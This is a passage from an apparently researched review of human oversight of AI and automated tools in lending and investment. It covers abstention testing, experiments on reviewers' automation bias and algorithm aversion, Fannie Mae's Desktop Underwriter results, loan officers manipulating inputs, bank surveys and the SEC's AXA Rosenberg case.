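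AbstentionBench's method is easy to copy. A validator could take 200 complete loan files, make a copy of each without the middle year's return, and ask the tool to describe the revenue trend in both versions. The validator would count any abstention on a complete file as a false abstention and any trend described from an incomplete file as an unsupported answer. If the tool abstained on all 200 incomplete files, the validator could say with 95% confidence that the tool misses fewer than about 1.5% of such gaps, provided future files resemble these.

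An analyst should check the incomplete files first, because the bank statements or a letter from the accountant may still show the missing year's revenue. If they do, an answer could be correct, and counting it as a failure would understate the tool's performance. The validator should also vary what is missing, since a tool might detect that a tax return is missing but not that a return is missing a page.

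An investment firm can build similar pairs from old annual reports, some with a newer filing available and some without. If the tool can search the register of filings, the firm can check whether it searches and uses the newer report. If the tool can't search, it can't determine whether a newer filing exists. It can only give the report's date and state that it hasn't checked for a later one, so the firm should count that answer as correct whether or not a newer filing exists.

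## Experiments on people who review AI recommendations

If a drafting tool wrongly writes that revenue grew steadily and no gate stops the memo, the analyst who reads it has the last good chance to catch the error. Researchers test how well people review AI advice by randomly varying the advice they receive, or what they may do with it, and comparing their decisions. Most experiments use scores or yes-or-no recommendations, which are much easier to study than memos.

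### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias can lead reviewers to follow wrong advice or stop looking for evidence against it, while algorithm aversion leads them to reject advice that is better than their own judgement. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey popularised the term "algorithm aversion" with a paper, first circulated in 2014, on people who avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. In 2018 they reported that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its answers, even slightly.

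The same person can have both problems. In a hypothetical example, a model makes 100 recommendations to lend or refuse, and 90 of them are right.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed | 88 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Agreement with the model | 90% | 90% |
| Correct final decisions | 96 | 82 |

The lender would have made 90 correct decisions without a reviewer, so reviewer A improves on the model's results and reviewer B worsens them, although both agree with the model equally often. Researchers can tell the two apart in an experiment because they know which recommendations were wrong.

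### Controlled tasks with loan applicants

*Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) summarises three principles that Ben Green and Yiling Chen proposed for people who make decisions with an algorithm's help. These people should predict more accurately than they would alone, judge the algorithm's accuracy and their own well enough to know when to rely on it, and use it without bias over race, gender or similar attributes. In 2019 Green and Chen tested whether people meet these principles by asking workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to estimate how likely loan applicants were to default. The algorithm's advice generally improved accuracy, but in every format the researchers tried, participants couldn't tell how accurate the algorithm was and responded to it in biased ways. Online workers with no lending experience may behave differently from credit officers.

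*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 people working in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. In the banking version, an applicant received the equivalent of €4.30, which tripled, and could return any amount of it. The professionals earned what one of the applicants they had chosen returned.

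The researchers randomly assigned participants to work with no AI, a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" model that used both and gave higher grades to men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. They told participants which kind of model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the two models to the same small extent. Even when a model graded one applicant well above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the model, but the groups with AI earned no more than the group without it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore interpret the results as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

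The advice still changed who got the money. The professionals favoured women without AI, showed no gender preference with the fair model, and favoured men with the generic model. The fair model didn't remove their nationality bias. A discriminatory system can therefore affect applicants even when its reviewers mostly disregard it, which is probably the most useful result for a lender.

The Commission's own summaries emphasise different findings. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers largely ignored the advice, while EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they were just as likely to follow an unfair system as a fair one. Both are accurate, but a reader of only the later one could easily conclude that the professionals had followed the AI blindly. The paper's conclusion also goes slightly beyond its data. It says people overrode the fair model to suit their own prejudices, but in the statistical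 analysis those prejudices had the same influence with or without AI.

Repayment of the "loan" in this experiment depends on whether a stranger chooses to return money, not on whether a business earns enough to repay it. Participants had no documents to check and only a few euros at stake, so inattention may explain some of their weak reliance on the models. In later interviews with 13 volunteers, participants asked for feedback on whether their decisions had been right and for guidance on when to override the AI, both of which a credit officer would also need.

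### Experiments at working lenders

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, studied companies that let their customers pay later, a form of lending called trade credit. The companies subscribed to a service called Credit2B, whose neural network recommends a credit limit for each customer. In November 2018 the researchers randomly gave about half of 428 lenders a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limits and told them to use it to account for private information. The other lenders saw each limit as a fixed number. None of the lenders knew they were in an experiment.

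Lenders with the slider departed from the model by 18% more than the control group did. Over the next two months, their customers' payment defaults, which included any late payment, fell by 13% more than the control group's. The improvement came from private companies without social media accounts, for which the model presumably had the least information. The slider made no detectable difference for public companies or for private companies with social media accounts.

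It led to worse results with customers that many suppliers were competing for. But orders at the lenders with sliders rose by 68% more than at the others, so these lenders may have deliberately accepted late payments in exchange for sales. A model that predicts only late payment would count such a decision as an error.

Before the experiment, lenders' actual loans already differed from the recommended limits by 62% on average. The study therefore compares more discretion with less, and can't show what would happen if a lender removed people altogether. The researchers also had to infer slider use from the amounts lent, and they hadn't registered their choice of customer groups in advance. Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

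A randomised experiment in car lending seems to point the other way. In *Rise of the Machines*, loans underwritten by an algorithm had 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than loans underwritten by people. The algorithm and the human underwriters did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, the humans did worse, while the algorithm's results stayed fairly stable.

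This weakens the case for sending hard cases to a person. Difficulty is probably a poor reason for referral unless the person knows something the model doesn't. A supplier may have visited its customer's warehouse or heard about a new contract, but an underwriter working from the same application form as the algorithm has no such advantage. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) also finds, in data from a small-business lender, that officers add more to profits when they use information that is hard to put into a model. For the $250,000 loan, an analyst can probably improve on the system if she phones the owner about the missing year, but she may not if she only rereads the two returns.

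#### Committees that can't decide

People also abstain from decisions. At BancaMia, a Colombian bank that lends to very small businesses, a credit committee that can't agree sends the application to a regional manager or asks the loan officer for more information. For *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, Paravisini and Schoar (2015) ran a four-month experiment in eight of the bank's branches, randomly choosing which applications came with a credit score.

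Without a score, committees left 11% of applications undecided. Scores cut that share by 4.6 percentage points, or about 42%. Referrals to the manager fell by 48% and requests for more information by 27%. The extra decisions don't appear to have been worse, since the experiment found no significant change in loan size or default. A separate comparison with similar branches found lower defaults and higher profits where committees had scores.

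The bank calculated the score from information already in the application, so it gave the committees no new evidence. At least some of their earlier abstentions were therefore probably false, meaning that members had enough evidence to decide but preferred not to, perhaps because nobody wanted to answer for a bad loan. When a lender's system falsely abstains, passing the case to a committee that fears blame may help very little.

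The loans were small, with an average request of about $1,550, and committees without scores rejected only 0.3% of the applications they decided, so the experiment is better evidence about indecision than about catching bad borrowers. A research assistant also sat in on the meetings, which may have made everyone more diligent.

### Robo-advice and disclosed performance

Experiments on investment advice mostly study the customers who receive it, not the professionals who check it. The working paper *Transparency Features in Robo-Advice* (Jonaityte, 2026) reviews seven studies of automated financial advice and related decisions. One of them, by Niszczota and Kaszás, found that people preferred human investment managers to algorithms.

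In online experiments by You, Yang and Li, showing people a simple overall figure for an AI system's past accuracy could raise their trust without making them less willing to take its advice. A detailed presentation of that accuracy made them less willing, apparently because it was tiring to read. Daschner and Obermaier varied the quality of the advice and found that people didn't necessarily trust nearly perfect advice more than moderately good advice, but bad advice sharply reduced their trust.

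If analysts react in the same way, one memo based on an outdated filing could lead them to dismiss a tool that is usually right. Preventing this is a reason to build a gate, largely separate from avoiding the loss on that one purchase.

People respond differently to AI advice when a person is involved, whether or not that person improves it. Jonaityte reports that in experiments by Sele and Chugunova, a human in the loop made people more willing to use automated decisions but made the decisions less accurate. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large European savings bank whose customers received advice either from an AI alone or from an AI and a banker who had the final say. Customers were more likely to follow the joint advice, particularly on riskier investments. The banker didn't make the advice worse, but customers seemed to respond more to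 the presence of a person than to any belief that she had improved it, so a client's confidence is poor evidence that anyone has checked the advice.

### When a person and a model beat the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The table gives average differences in Hedges' g, which uses standard deviations as its unit so that studies with different scoring can be compared.

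| Person and AI together, compared with | Average difference |
|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, where that was the person | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where that was the AI | −0.54 |
| The better of the two, in decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, in tasks that create something | +0.19 (not clearly different from zero) |

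If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of −0.23 means that the average human-AI combination scores at about the 41st percentile of the human or the AI alone, whichever is better. A vendor can truthfully tell a lender that people do better with AI than without it, but the lender might do better still by using only the people or only the AI, whichever performs better alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with tasks that used the same design and an equally accurate AI. When people looked for fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. The combined score was lower than the AI's because people rejected some of its good advice. When people identified birds, they were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. The researchers suspect that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when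 to ignore it.

#### How far the result applies to current models

Nearly all of these experiments predate the models that lenders now use. The meta-analysis makes it reasonable to predict that, as models improve, more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews, where a reviewer with the same information as the model lowers accuracy. But a lender can't assume that its own result would be near the average of −0.23, because results differed greatly between experiments and chance explains only about 2% of the variation.

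The comparison also applies better to reviewing a score than to reviewing a memo. Only about 10% of the results came from tasks in which people created something, and a credit memo involves both writing and deciding. No published randomised experiment seems to have had loan officers, analysts or investment advisers review text drafted by a language model. This differs from accepting or rejecting one number, because the analyst has to find the one unsupported word among forty reasonable claims, in prose that reads equally well throughout.

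The meta-analysis provides even less evidence about gates. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance. Those combinations slightly outperformed the better of the two working alone, with an effect size of 0.22, but with so few results this could easily be chance. Researchers had therefore barely tested the arrangement in which a lender's system handles clear cases and refers the rest to a person.

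### Remedies for passive approval

#### Recording one's own judgement first

For one group of applications, Paravisini and Schoar had the committee reach a provisional decision before seeing the score, which members knew would appear immediately afterwards. The share of applications decided rose by 3.9 percentage points before the score appeared, and the total increase was 5.2 points once it had. Three-quarters of the increase came from expecting the score. Members apparently made better use of what they already knew because their colleagues were about to see a score that might contradict them.

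The committees almost never changed their provisional decisions. Deciding before seeing the draft protects a reviewer's independence, but it may also make her stubborn. An analyst who has written down the wrong revenue figure might not recheck it, even after seeing a correct draft. A lender could require an explanation whenever her figures differ from the draft's.

*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) tests a variation in which people always predict first and the system gives advice only when it is likely to help. Mechanical Turk workers each assessed 50 criminal defendants, and selective advice improved their predictions more than constant advice did. A lender could adapt this by having the system withhold its advice when it matches the analyst's first judgement, though assessing pretrial risk is very different from assessing credit.

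#### Asking for disagreement

Telling reviewers to be critical is the easiest remedy, and some field evidence supports it. *The Power of Disagreement*, a field experiment on loan evaluations, found that officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when researchers encouraged them to evaluate AI recommendations critically, as co-author Tian Lu explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). The effect could fade as the instruction becomes familiar. A lender should avoid rewarding disagreement itself, since Reviewer B in the first table already disagrees with nine correct recommendations.

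#### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

Designers often add an explanation or a confidence level to improve review. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither made a significant difference on average. The professionals in the Commission's experiment also received a grade for every characteristic of each applicant, and they followed the models only slightly more often than chance.

Unlike an explanation of how the model reached its answer, evidence lets the reviewer check whether the answer is true. For the loan memo, a helpful screen would show the revenue from each tax return in order, leave the middle year blank, and require the analyst to write the sentence about growth herself. This design is probably better than an explanation, but the lending experiments didn't test it, so a lender that adopts it should measure whether it works.

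#### Seeded errors

A lender can measure how well an analyst catches faults by adding memos with known faults to her queue. The measure is rough, but much better than a guess. If she catches 24 of 30, her true rate is probably between 61% and 92%.

Seeding may improve review as well as measure it, because an analyst who knows that some memos contain planted errors has a reason to keep looking. But planting errors also distorts the measurement. If one in 100 ordinary memos is faulty and the lender adds five faulty ones, the analyst sees six faulty memos instead of one and may become more alert than usual. The lender must also remove the planted memos before anyone can send money.

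#### Workload limits

None of the lending experiments randomly assigned reviewers to a lighter workload. But BancaMia's committees took longer to review applications when they had a score, which is a caution for managers who expect AI to save reviewers' time. They spent 4.7 minutes on an application without a score and about 0.8 minutes more with one, which adds about half an hour over 40 applications. The extra time went mostly to applications that already took the longest.

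The committees did decide more cases, so the bank saved time elsewhere. But a lender that introduces a drafting tool and doubles each analyst's quota in the same month won't know which one caused any change in the errors analysts miss.

### Oversight as a shield for the system

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that people generally can't do the checking that oversight policies require of them. He also argued that these policies legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer any objection to its algorithm by pointing to the person who supervises it. He wrote about governments, but a bank can give the same answer to an examiner.

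Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system's failure may absorb the blame for it despite having had little control, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. This protects the system and those who built it. An analyst with twelve minutes for each memo and no access to the register of company filings is in that operator's position. If the shares collapse, the firm will find her name on the memo, but not the names of the executive who set her workload or the developer who left out the search.

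The experiments partly support both critics. A discriminatory model influenced professionals' choices even after a warning, and customers at the savings bank found advice more persuasive because a person was involved. But lenders with the slider reduced late payments from customers the model had little data on, and loan officers did better after being encouraged to be critical. A firm can choose what its reviewers see, when they see it and how many cases they handle, and then measure the result.

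Green similarly proposed that agencies show evidence that people can perform the oversight before relying on it. The value of that evidence depends on whether a firm would act on bad results. Green's criticism would fully apply to a lender that found its analysts caught only 30% of planted errors and still used their signatures as its main safeguard. The oversight would have some effect if the lender instead reduced their workload or suspended the tool. To address Elish's concern, the firm would still need to record who set the workload and who designed the screen, so that responsibility doesn't stop with the analyst.

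### From the laboratory to the credit desk

The main advantage of all these studies is randomisation. If a lender gives its best officers a new tool and their loans perform well, the officers' skill alone may explain the result. Choosing at random who gets the tool rules out that explanation. In a laboratory, researchers can also check decisions against known answers, which a credit desk may not have for years.

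Laboratory experiments leave out much of what makes review difficult. In the hotel task the AI was wrong more than a quarter of the time, while an analyst might read fifty sound memos before reaching a bad one. Participants don't have a loan officer asking them when the deal will close. They usually earn a small bonus for accuracy, whereas an officer's pay may depend on how much she lends. Incentives matter enough in such studies that *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) is entirely about how to design them.

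People also change as they use a system. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) distinguishes trials that randomise individual decisions from those that randomise decision-makers or whole groups of them, and it records whether a study measured the effects of repeated use. Both mattered at BancaMia, where the same committees handled applications with and without scores and seem to have learned to work out the score for themselves. In the first month, the share of applications decided was eight percentage points higher with scores than without, but by the third month there was no difference. Costello and colleagues avoided this problem by randomising whole companies, but they needed hundreds of them.

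A lender could run its own trial by having half its analysts record their judgement before reading the draft, then comparing how many planted errors each half catches. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 80%, it would need about 80 memos with planted errors in each half, and more if only a few analysts take part, since one careless person could distort the result. At 200 memos a week, with errors planted in one in fifty, the trial would take 40 weeks. Planting errors in one in twenty would shorten it to 16 weeks, but the analysts would see far more errors than usual.

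## Field data and surveys from lenders and investment firms

Most experiments on reviewers last weeks or months, but US mortgage lenders have used an automated screening system, Desktop Underwriter (DU), since 1995. Fannie Mae, a government-controlled company that buys mortgages from lenders, runs it. A lender enters the application and the borrower's credit report, and DU recommends whether the loan is fit to sell to Fannie Mae. DU estimates risk and doesn't draft memos, so its history is better evidence about referring applications to human reviewers than about whether reviewers catch misleading wording in a memo.

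### Desktop Underwriter's four results

The lender's next step depends on which of four results it gets.

| Result | What it means | What the lender does next |
|---|---|---|
| Approve/Eligible | The risk is acceptable and the loan meets Fannie Mae's purchase rules | Verifies the data, meets the listed conditions and decides |
| Approve/Ineligible | The risk is acceptable, but the loan breaks a purchase rule | Changes the loan, or underwrites it manually if the rules allow |
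| Refer with Caution | The risk is too high for a DU loan | Checks the data, resubmits if something was wrong or missing, and may then underwrite manually |
| Out of Scope | DU can't assess this product, mortgage or borrower | Must underwrite manually |

Despite its name, Refer with Caution is a conclusion, because DU has assessed the loan and found too much risk. DU abstains only when it returns Out of Scope. Homebuyer.com's *Fannie Mae Guidelines* reproduces the official text, which defines this result as DU being "unable to underwrite" the case.

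People can easily mistake an unfavorable result for an abstention. Another Homebuyer.com guide, by the site's "research agent", tells borrowers that a "refer" result means DU couldn't make an automated decision. An underwriter who believed this would open a risky file without knowing that DU's result was already unfavorable.

After a Refer with Caution, Fannie Mae's *B3-2-07* (2019) tells the lender to check the borrower's income, assets and debts, look for errors in the credit report, and find out whether anything outside the data explains past trouble. Suppose DU counted a $600 monthly payment on a debt the borrower has already paid off. If the lender corrects the entry and resubmits the case, DU may approve it. If DU returns Refer with Caution again, the lender can underwrite the loan manually, provided Fannie Mae accepts manual underwriting for that type of loan.

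### Who answers for the mortgage

The lender makes the decision whatever DU recommends. Fannie Mae's *B3-2-01, General Information on DU* (2021) requires the lender to use "prudent underwriting judgment" and make sure it left out no data that might have changed the result. The lender must also look for adverse or contradictory information that DU didn't analyse. If the credit report shows a foreclosure that DU missed, for example, the lender has to work out whether the loan still meets the rules. The July 2025 version keeps these duties.

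Instructing reviewers to check evidence the system didn't use is more useful than a general requirement for human oversight. At an investment firm, the same instruction would have analysts search for newer filings before approving an equity memo.

Lenders also have a financial reason to follow DU. When a lender sells a mortgage to Fannie Mae, it makes promises about the loan, called representations and warranties, and may have to buy the loan back if they prove false. Fannie Mae waives some of these promises for eligible DU loans, but not for those with a Refer with Caution result. Under Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide*, a lender also loses the waiver if the loan's data moves outside set tolerances and the lender doesn't resubmit the case.

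A lender that manually approves a referred loan therefore takes on more risk than one that follows DU's approval. Fannie Mae's *B3-1-01, Comprehensive Risk Assessment* (2025) makes the lender "fully responsible" for evaluating the delinquency risk when it underwrites manually. The underwriter may be right to disagree with DU about the borrower, but Fannie Mae, the main customer for the loan, still uses DU as its standard for assessing that risk on every mortgage it buys. Some lenders probably respond by refusing referred applicants without much review, so that a referral has the same effect as a refusal, as the low scores did in the SCHUFA case.

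Fannie Mae also generally requires the lender to update the data and run DU again when facts change, for example if the borrower takes on another debt before closing. If the lender reruns DU after closing and gets an ineligible result, it can't sell the loan to Fannie Mae, even though the borrower already has the money.

Record-keeping is weaker. DU archives a case 270 days after its last update or 540 days after its creation, whichever comes first, and nobody can restore it. If the borrower stops paying in the third year, only the lender's own copies of the reports will show what DU recommended.

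### How often DU refers cases

Fannie Mae adjusts DU's approval standard as the market changes. *Enhancing the Credit Risk Assessment to Provide Greater Certainty in Lending* (Schwartz and Threadgill, 2024) describes how Fannie Mae tightened it in April 2020, when the pandemic made the economy uncertain, and again in 2022 and 2023 as the housing market cooled. Version 12.0, announced in late 2024, removed some of these restrictions. Because the result depends on how much risk Fannie Mae will accept as well as on the borrower, the same borrower could have received an approval in 2021 and a Refer with Caution in 2023 with no change in her finances.

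Schwartz and Threadgill, who wrote the paper for Fannie Mae, report that version 12.0 ranks loans by risk 14% better than its predecessor. They also report that a measure of how accurately it predicts the level of credit problems improved by a factor of about 4.5. They don't define either measure, so an outsider can't tell how many bad loans the new version would stop.

The paper reports that about 18% of recent applications had student debt, but not what share of applications DU referred or couldn't assess, or how referred loans performed when lenders approved them manually. US lenders report automated recommendations to regulators under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, but regulators keep them confidential, so the public can't calculate each lender's referral rate.

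Fannie Mae has also tried to collect more evidence about applicants with little or no credit history. In a recent set of such applications, about 2% had enough rent payments in their bank data for DU to use. Adding rent payments from credit reports would have raised the share to 4.1%, leaving DU without usable rent history for about 96%.

### Lenders that are stricter than the system

In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Federal Reserve economists Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) used the confidential data to compare lenders' decisions with the recommendations of DU and other government-related systems. They found that lenders don't always follow the recommendations, often because of overlays, which are standards stricter than the system's. For example, a lender might refuse anyone with less than three months' savings, even if DU approves the loan. Lenders set overlays partly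 because they fear having to buy loans back.

Unlike an override, an overlay is a policy that can apply to every applicant. In the study, loans from stricter lenders performed better than the recorded risk factors would predict, which suggests that the stricter standards screened out some real risk. But a lender could get the same improvement by applying a savings rule mechanically, so the result doesn't show that underwriters make good decisions when they depart from recommendations case by case.

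The researchers also tested whether departures from the recommendations hid racial bias. After accounting for the recommendations and the main risk factors, they found that lenders refused Black applicants about 2 percentage points more often than White applicants, and Hispanic and Asian applicants about 1 point more often. The gaps were close to zero among the least strict lenders. A comparable study of lending in the early 1990s found gaps of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants. Bhutta and colleagues conclude that risk factors missing from their data explain at least part of the remaining gap, which therefore overstates unequal treatment.

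Lenders often attributed these unexplained refusals to unverified information or an incomplete application. The researchers cite other work in which minority applicants were more likely to complete an application when a minority loan officer handled it. A completeness gate applied identically to every file could therefore still stop more applicants from one group if staff gave them less help with the paperwork. A lender can check for this by comparing, between groups, how often applicants eventually complete held applications and how many times staff contacted each applicant.

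### Officers who change the inputs

Loan officers can get around a cut-off score without overriding it, by changing the data they enter. Tobias Berg, Manju Puri and Jörg Rocholl studied this at a German bank that based its loans on hard information, such as income and debts, and rewarded officers for the volume they lent. When an application fell short of the cut-off, officers were more likely to enter it several times with different figures. Loans that took more attempts defaulted more often, which suggests that some of the changes were manipulation rather than corrections.

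Fannie Mae's DU also warns the lender about an unusually high number of resubmissions, because they may result from data manipulation, according to *B3-2-11, DU Underwriting Findings Report* (2022). The warning doesn't affect DU's recommendation. This is reasonable, since Fannie Mae tells lenders to correct errors and resubmit, but it means someone at the lender has to investigate.

Generative systems make repeated attempts even easier, because an analyst can request a new draft without changing any figures. If a bad memo has a 10% chance of passing the gates each time, and the attempts are independent, at least one of five drafts will pass 41% of the time. A lender should log every attempt, including failed ones, and require a supporting document for every changed input. It should also check each document's contents, because a loan officer under pressure could satisfy a gate that only counts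 tax returns by uploading the same return twice.

### Why overridden loans are hard to judge

Suppose a lender's model recommends refusing a group of applicants with an average default probability of 20%. Officers override the model and lend to 100 of them, and 12 default. The default rate is 5% among loans the model recommended approving.

The model expected 20 of these 100 borrowers to default and only 12 did, so the officers may have picked the better ones. A manager who only compares 12% with 5% will miss this and conclude that the officers have poor judgement. Even if the officers chose well, these loans lose the lender 16 cents per $100, using the gains and losses from the earlier loan example ($8 and $60 per $100).

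Even the 20% is uncertain, because the lender never sees how refused applicants would have repaid. The officers may also have asked for more collateral or lent less than the applicant requested, and those terms may explain the lower default rate.

Officers tend to override cases where they know something about the borrower, so good results on 100 overrides don't show that they would do well on the next 1,000 files if the lender made them review everything. The randomised trial of sliders at trade-credit lenders avoided much of this problem. A lender can't avoid it using ordinary records, but it can at least have officers write down the reason for each override beforehand, then compare results by reason. If "the owner has a new contract" predicts repayment and "good impression at the meeting" doesn't, the lender can allow overrides for the first reason and not the second.

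### AI scoring and long relationships in Italy

A bank that has lent to a business for years often knows things about it that other lenders don't. The bank can use this knowledge to charge more in good times, because the business would struggle to get a fair offer elsewhere (economists call this rent extraction). In bad times, the bank may keep lending when a new lender would not. *Artificial intelligence and relationship lending* (Gambacorta, Sabatini and Schiaffi, 2025), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, examines whether AI credit scoring changes this pattern.

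*Artificial intelligence and relationship lending* uses data on Italian banks from the start of 2019 to the end of 2020. Ruzzier (2025), in a discussion with the same title, explains that the paper matches a survey of which banks used AI for credit scoring with quarterly records of loans and interest rates, the length of each lending relationship, and firms' balance sheets.

Gambacorta and colleagues report that in normal times, AI reduced rent extraction in lending relationships of the same length, which benefited borrowers. But when Covid struck, AI gave borrowers no additional protection in either the amount of credit or the interest rate. They conclude that AI weakens relationship lending's usual tendency to cushion firms in bad times, and that this also affects firms' investment and employment.

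The banks chose whether to adopt AI, so those that did may have differed from the rest in other ways. The pandemic was also an unusual recession, in which the Italian state guaranteed many loans. The study measured whether a bank used AI in scoring, but not whether its officers could override a score or how often they did.

The result still raises a concern about referral. In a crisis, a model trained on ordinary years should abstain more often and refer cases to someone who knows the business. Those referrals will be much less useful if AI scoring has led the bank to stop gathering that knowledge. The study doesn't test this explanation, but a lender could check how many of its officers have recently spoken to the borrowers whose files they would receive.

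### Analysts and AI-managed portfolios

In a 2024 paper, Sean Cao, Wei Jiang, Junbo Wang and Baozhong Yang built an AI analyst that used company disclosures along with industry and economic data. It beat most human analysts at predicting stock returns. People did better on companies where institutional knowledge mattered more, such as those that had many intangible assets or were in financial distress. Combining human and AI forecasts improved on the AI alone and greatly reduced extreme errors.

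This seems to contradict the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. The results may differ because Cao and his colleagues combined the forecasts statistically, so no analyst had to read the AI's forecast and decide whether to believe it. Their result is a good argument for having an analyst form her own view of the company, but a much weaker one for having her approve a finished memo.

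The evidence that AI makes money when it controls a portfolio is thin. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) reviewed public research up to the end of August 2026 and found no general AI method that had persistently earned more than its risks and costs would explain across different market conditions. It cites a 2026 study of AI-managed household portfolios by Carlin and colleagues, which tested the AI on future prices instead of past ones. The portfolios could be concentrated in a few holdings without earning statistically significant abnormal returns. Their owners may therefore have taken extra risk without being compensated for it, although a lack of significance doesn't prove that the AI had no skill.

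Tests on past prices can be badly misleading because a language model may have learned the outcome in training. Zhu and Cai cite research in which models appeared to forecast but were recalling financial facts. A firm that tests its drafting tool on old annual reports has the same problem. A model that gives the newer debt figure may have recalled it from training instead of searching the register of filings. It won't be able to recall figures from a report published last week, so the firm should check the search log as well as the answer.

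Some households have started to give AI agents control over trades. In July 2026 the broker Robinhood reported nearly 100,000 accounts on its Agentic Trading service, where agents place orders within the permissions on each account. The accounts held more than $100 million in total, or a little over $1,000 each on average. These figures come from the company and don't show how many accounts were active or made a profit. They also don't compare customers who approve each order with customers who don't, and an investment firm would need that comparison before removing its own approval step.

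Zhu and Cai also recommend comparing a portfolio system with a policy of never trading, the investment equivalent of always abstaining. If an agent can't beat that policy after accounting for costs and risk, the firm has no financial reason to let the agent trade.

### Surveys of autonomy and accountability

*Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports the results of a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries. FT Longitude, a research company in the Financial Times group, ran the survey with SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI products to banks.

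| Answer | Share of banks |
|---|---|
| Use some form of AI in credit and risk decisions | 299 of 300 |
| Use generative AI for decision-making | 82% |
| Use agentic AI | 41% |
| Expect autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031 | 76% |
| Would use a model they couldn't explain if it performed better | 63% |
| Have fully operational, embedded AI governance | 18% |
| Have no defined "kill switch" for models that cross preset limits | 42% |
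| Have no dedicated policy on AI model risk | 26% |
| Have at least one language model outside formal governance | 92% |

If every bank answered both questions, at least 24% use generative AI for decision-making and have no defined kill switch, because those two shares, 82% and 42%, add up to 124%. That is worrying, but "decision-making" could mean anything from summarising a tax return to approving a loan. A kill switch also wouldn't help with the loan memo, because the model that wrote it may not have crossed any limit.

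The survey's sponsors have an interest in showing that banks' governance lags behind their ambitions, because banks may then buy products to close the gap. Only 36% of the banks surveyed continuously retrain or update their models, which the survey also presents as a weakness. But a model that changes constantly is harder to validate, so some of the other 64% may be holding back out of caution.

In a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in November 2024, firms reported that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making. About a quarter of those were semi-autonomous, meaning that the system makes some decisions alone but involves a person in critical or ambiguous cases. Only 2% of all uses were fully autonomous.

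The British 2% is a share of AI uses in 2024, while the 76% in the FT Longitude survey is a share of banks worldwide that expect something to happen by 2031, so the two figures don't form a trend. For example, a bank that lets one of its 50 AI tools make credit decisions alone could count towards both.

In the British survey, 84% of firms had a person accountable for their AI framework, but that person may never see a credit memo.

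Survey answers generally describe policy better than practice, since a head of risk may know that analysts must review every memo but not how carefully they do so. Answers also depend on who is asking. A firm has good reason to emphasise human control when its regulator asks, while an executive answering a survey sponsored by technology companies may prefer to sound ambitious.

### Published abstention rates

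No bank or investment firm seems to regularly publish how often its AI abstains or how many of those abstentions were false. Firms have little reason to volunteer the abstention rate, because a high rate makes the system look weak and a low one leads people to ask whether it should have abstained more often.

The closest figure may come from Upstart, a US company that runs a lending platform for banks and credit unions. It reports that around 90% of its loans in 2024 needed no human work on its part. But this figure leaves out applications that didn't lead to a loan. Suppose a lender gets 1,000 applications, and its system makes 300 loans automatically and abstains on 400 applications. Of those 400, 30 become loans after a person reviews them, and the other 370 applicants give up or are refused. The lender can report that 91% of its loans were fully automated, even though its system abstained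 on 40% of applications.

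## Case reports of failed controls and unclear ownership

Regulators' orders describe failed controls in far more detail than surveys do, because investigators can read a firm's records and question its staff. Most of the cases here were settled without a court testing the facts. The Massachusetts case against the student lender Earnest is the only one in which the authority blamed AI models. The investment cases concern trading software and quantitative models, but an AI system needs the same controls.

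### AXA Rosenberg's hidden error

AXA Rosenberg managed money for institutions using a model that chose investments largely without human involvement. One affiliate built the model and others used it to run client portfolios. Part of the model estimated risks, such as having too much money in one industry. Another part, the optimizer, weighed those risks against expected returns.

In April 2007, AXA Rosenberg introduced a new risk model, and two programmers wrote the code that connected it to the optimizer. Some risk figures arrived as decimals and others as percentages, and the code did not convert them to the same unit. A 5% risk written as 0.05 would count for a hundredth of one written as 5. The SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011) found that nobody had independently checked the programmers' work and that simulations before the launch had missed the error. A more specific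 test, such as doubling one industry's risk and checking that the optimizer invested less in that industry, would probably have exposed the error.

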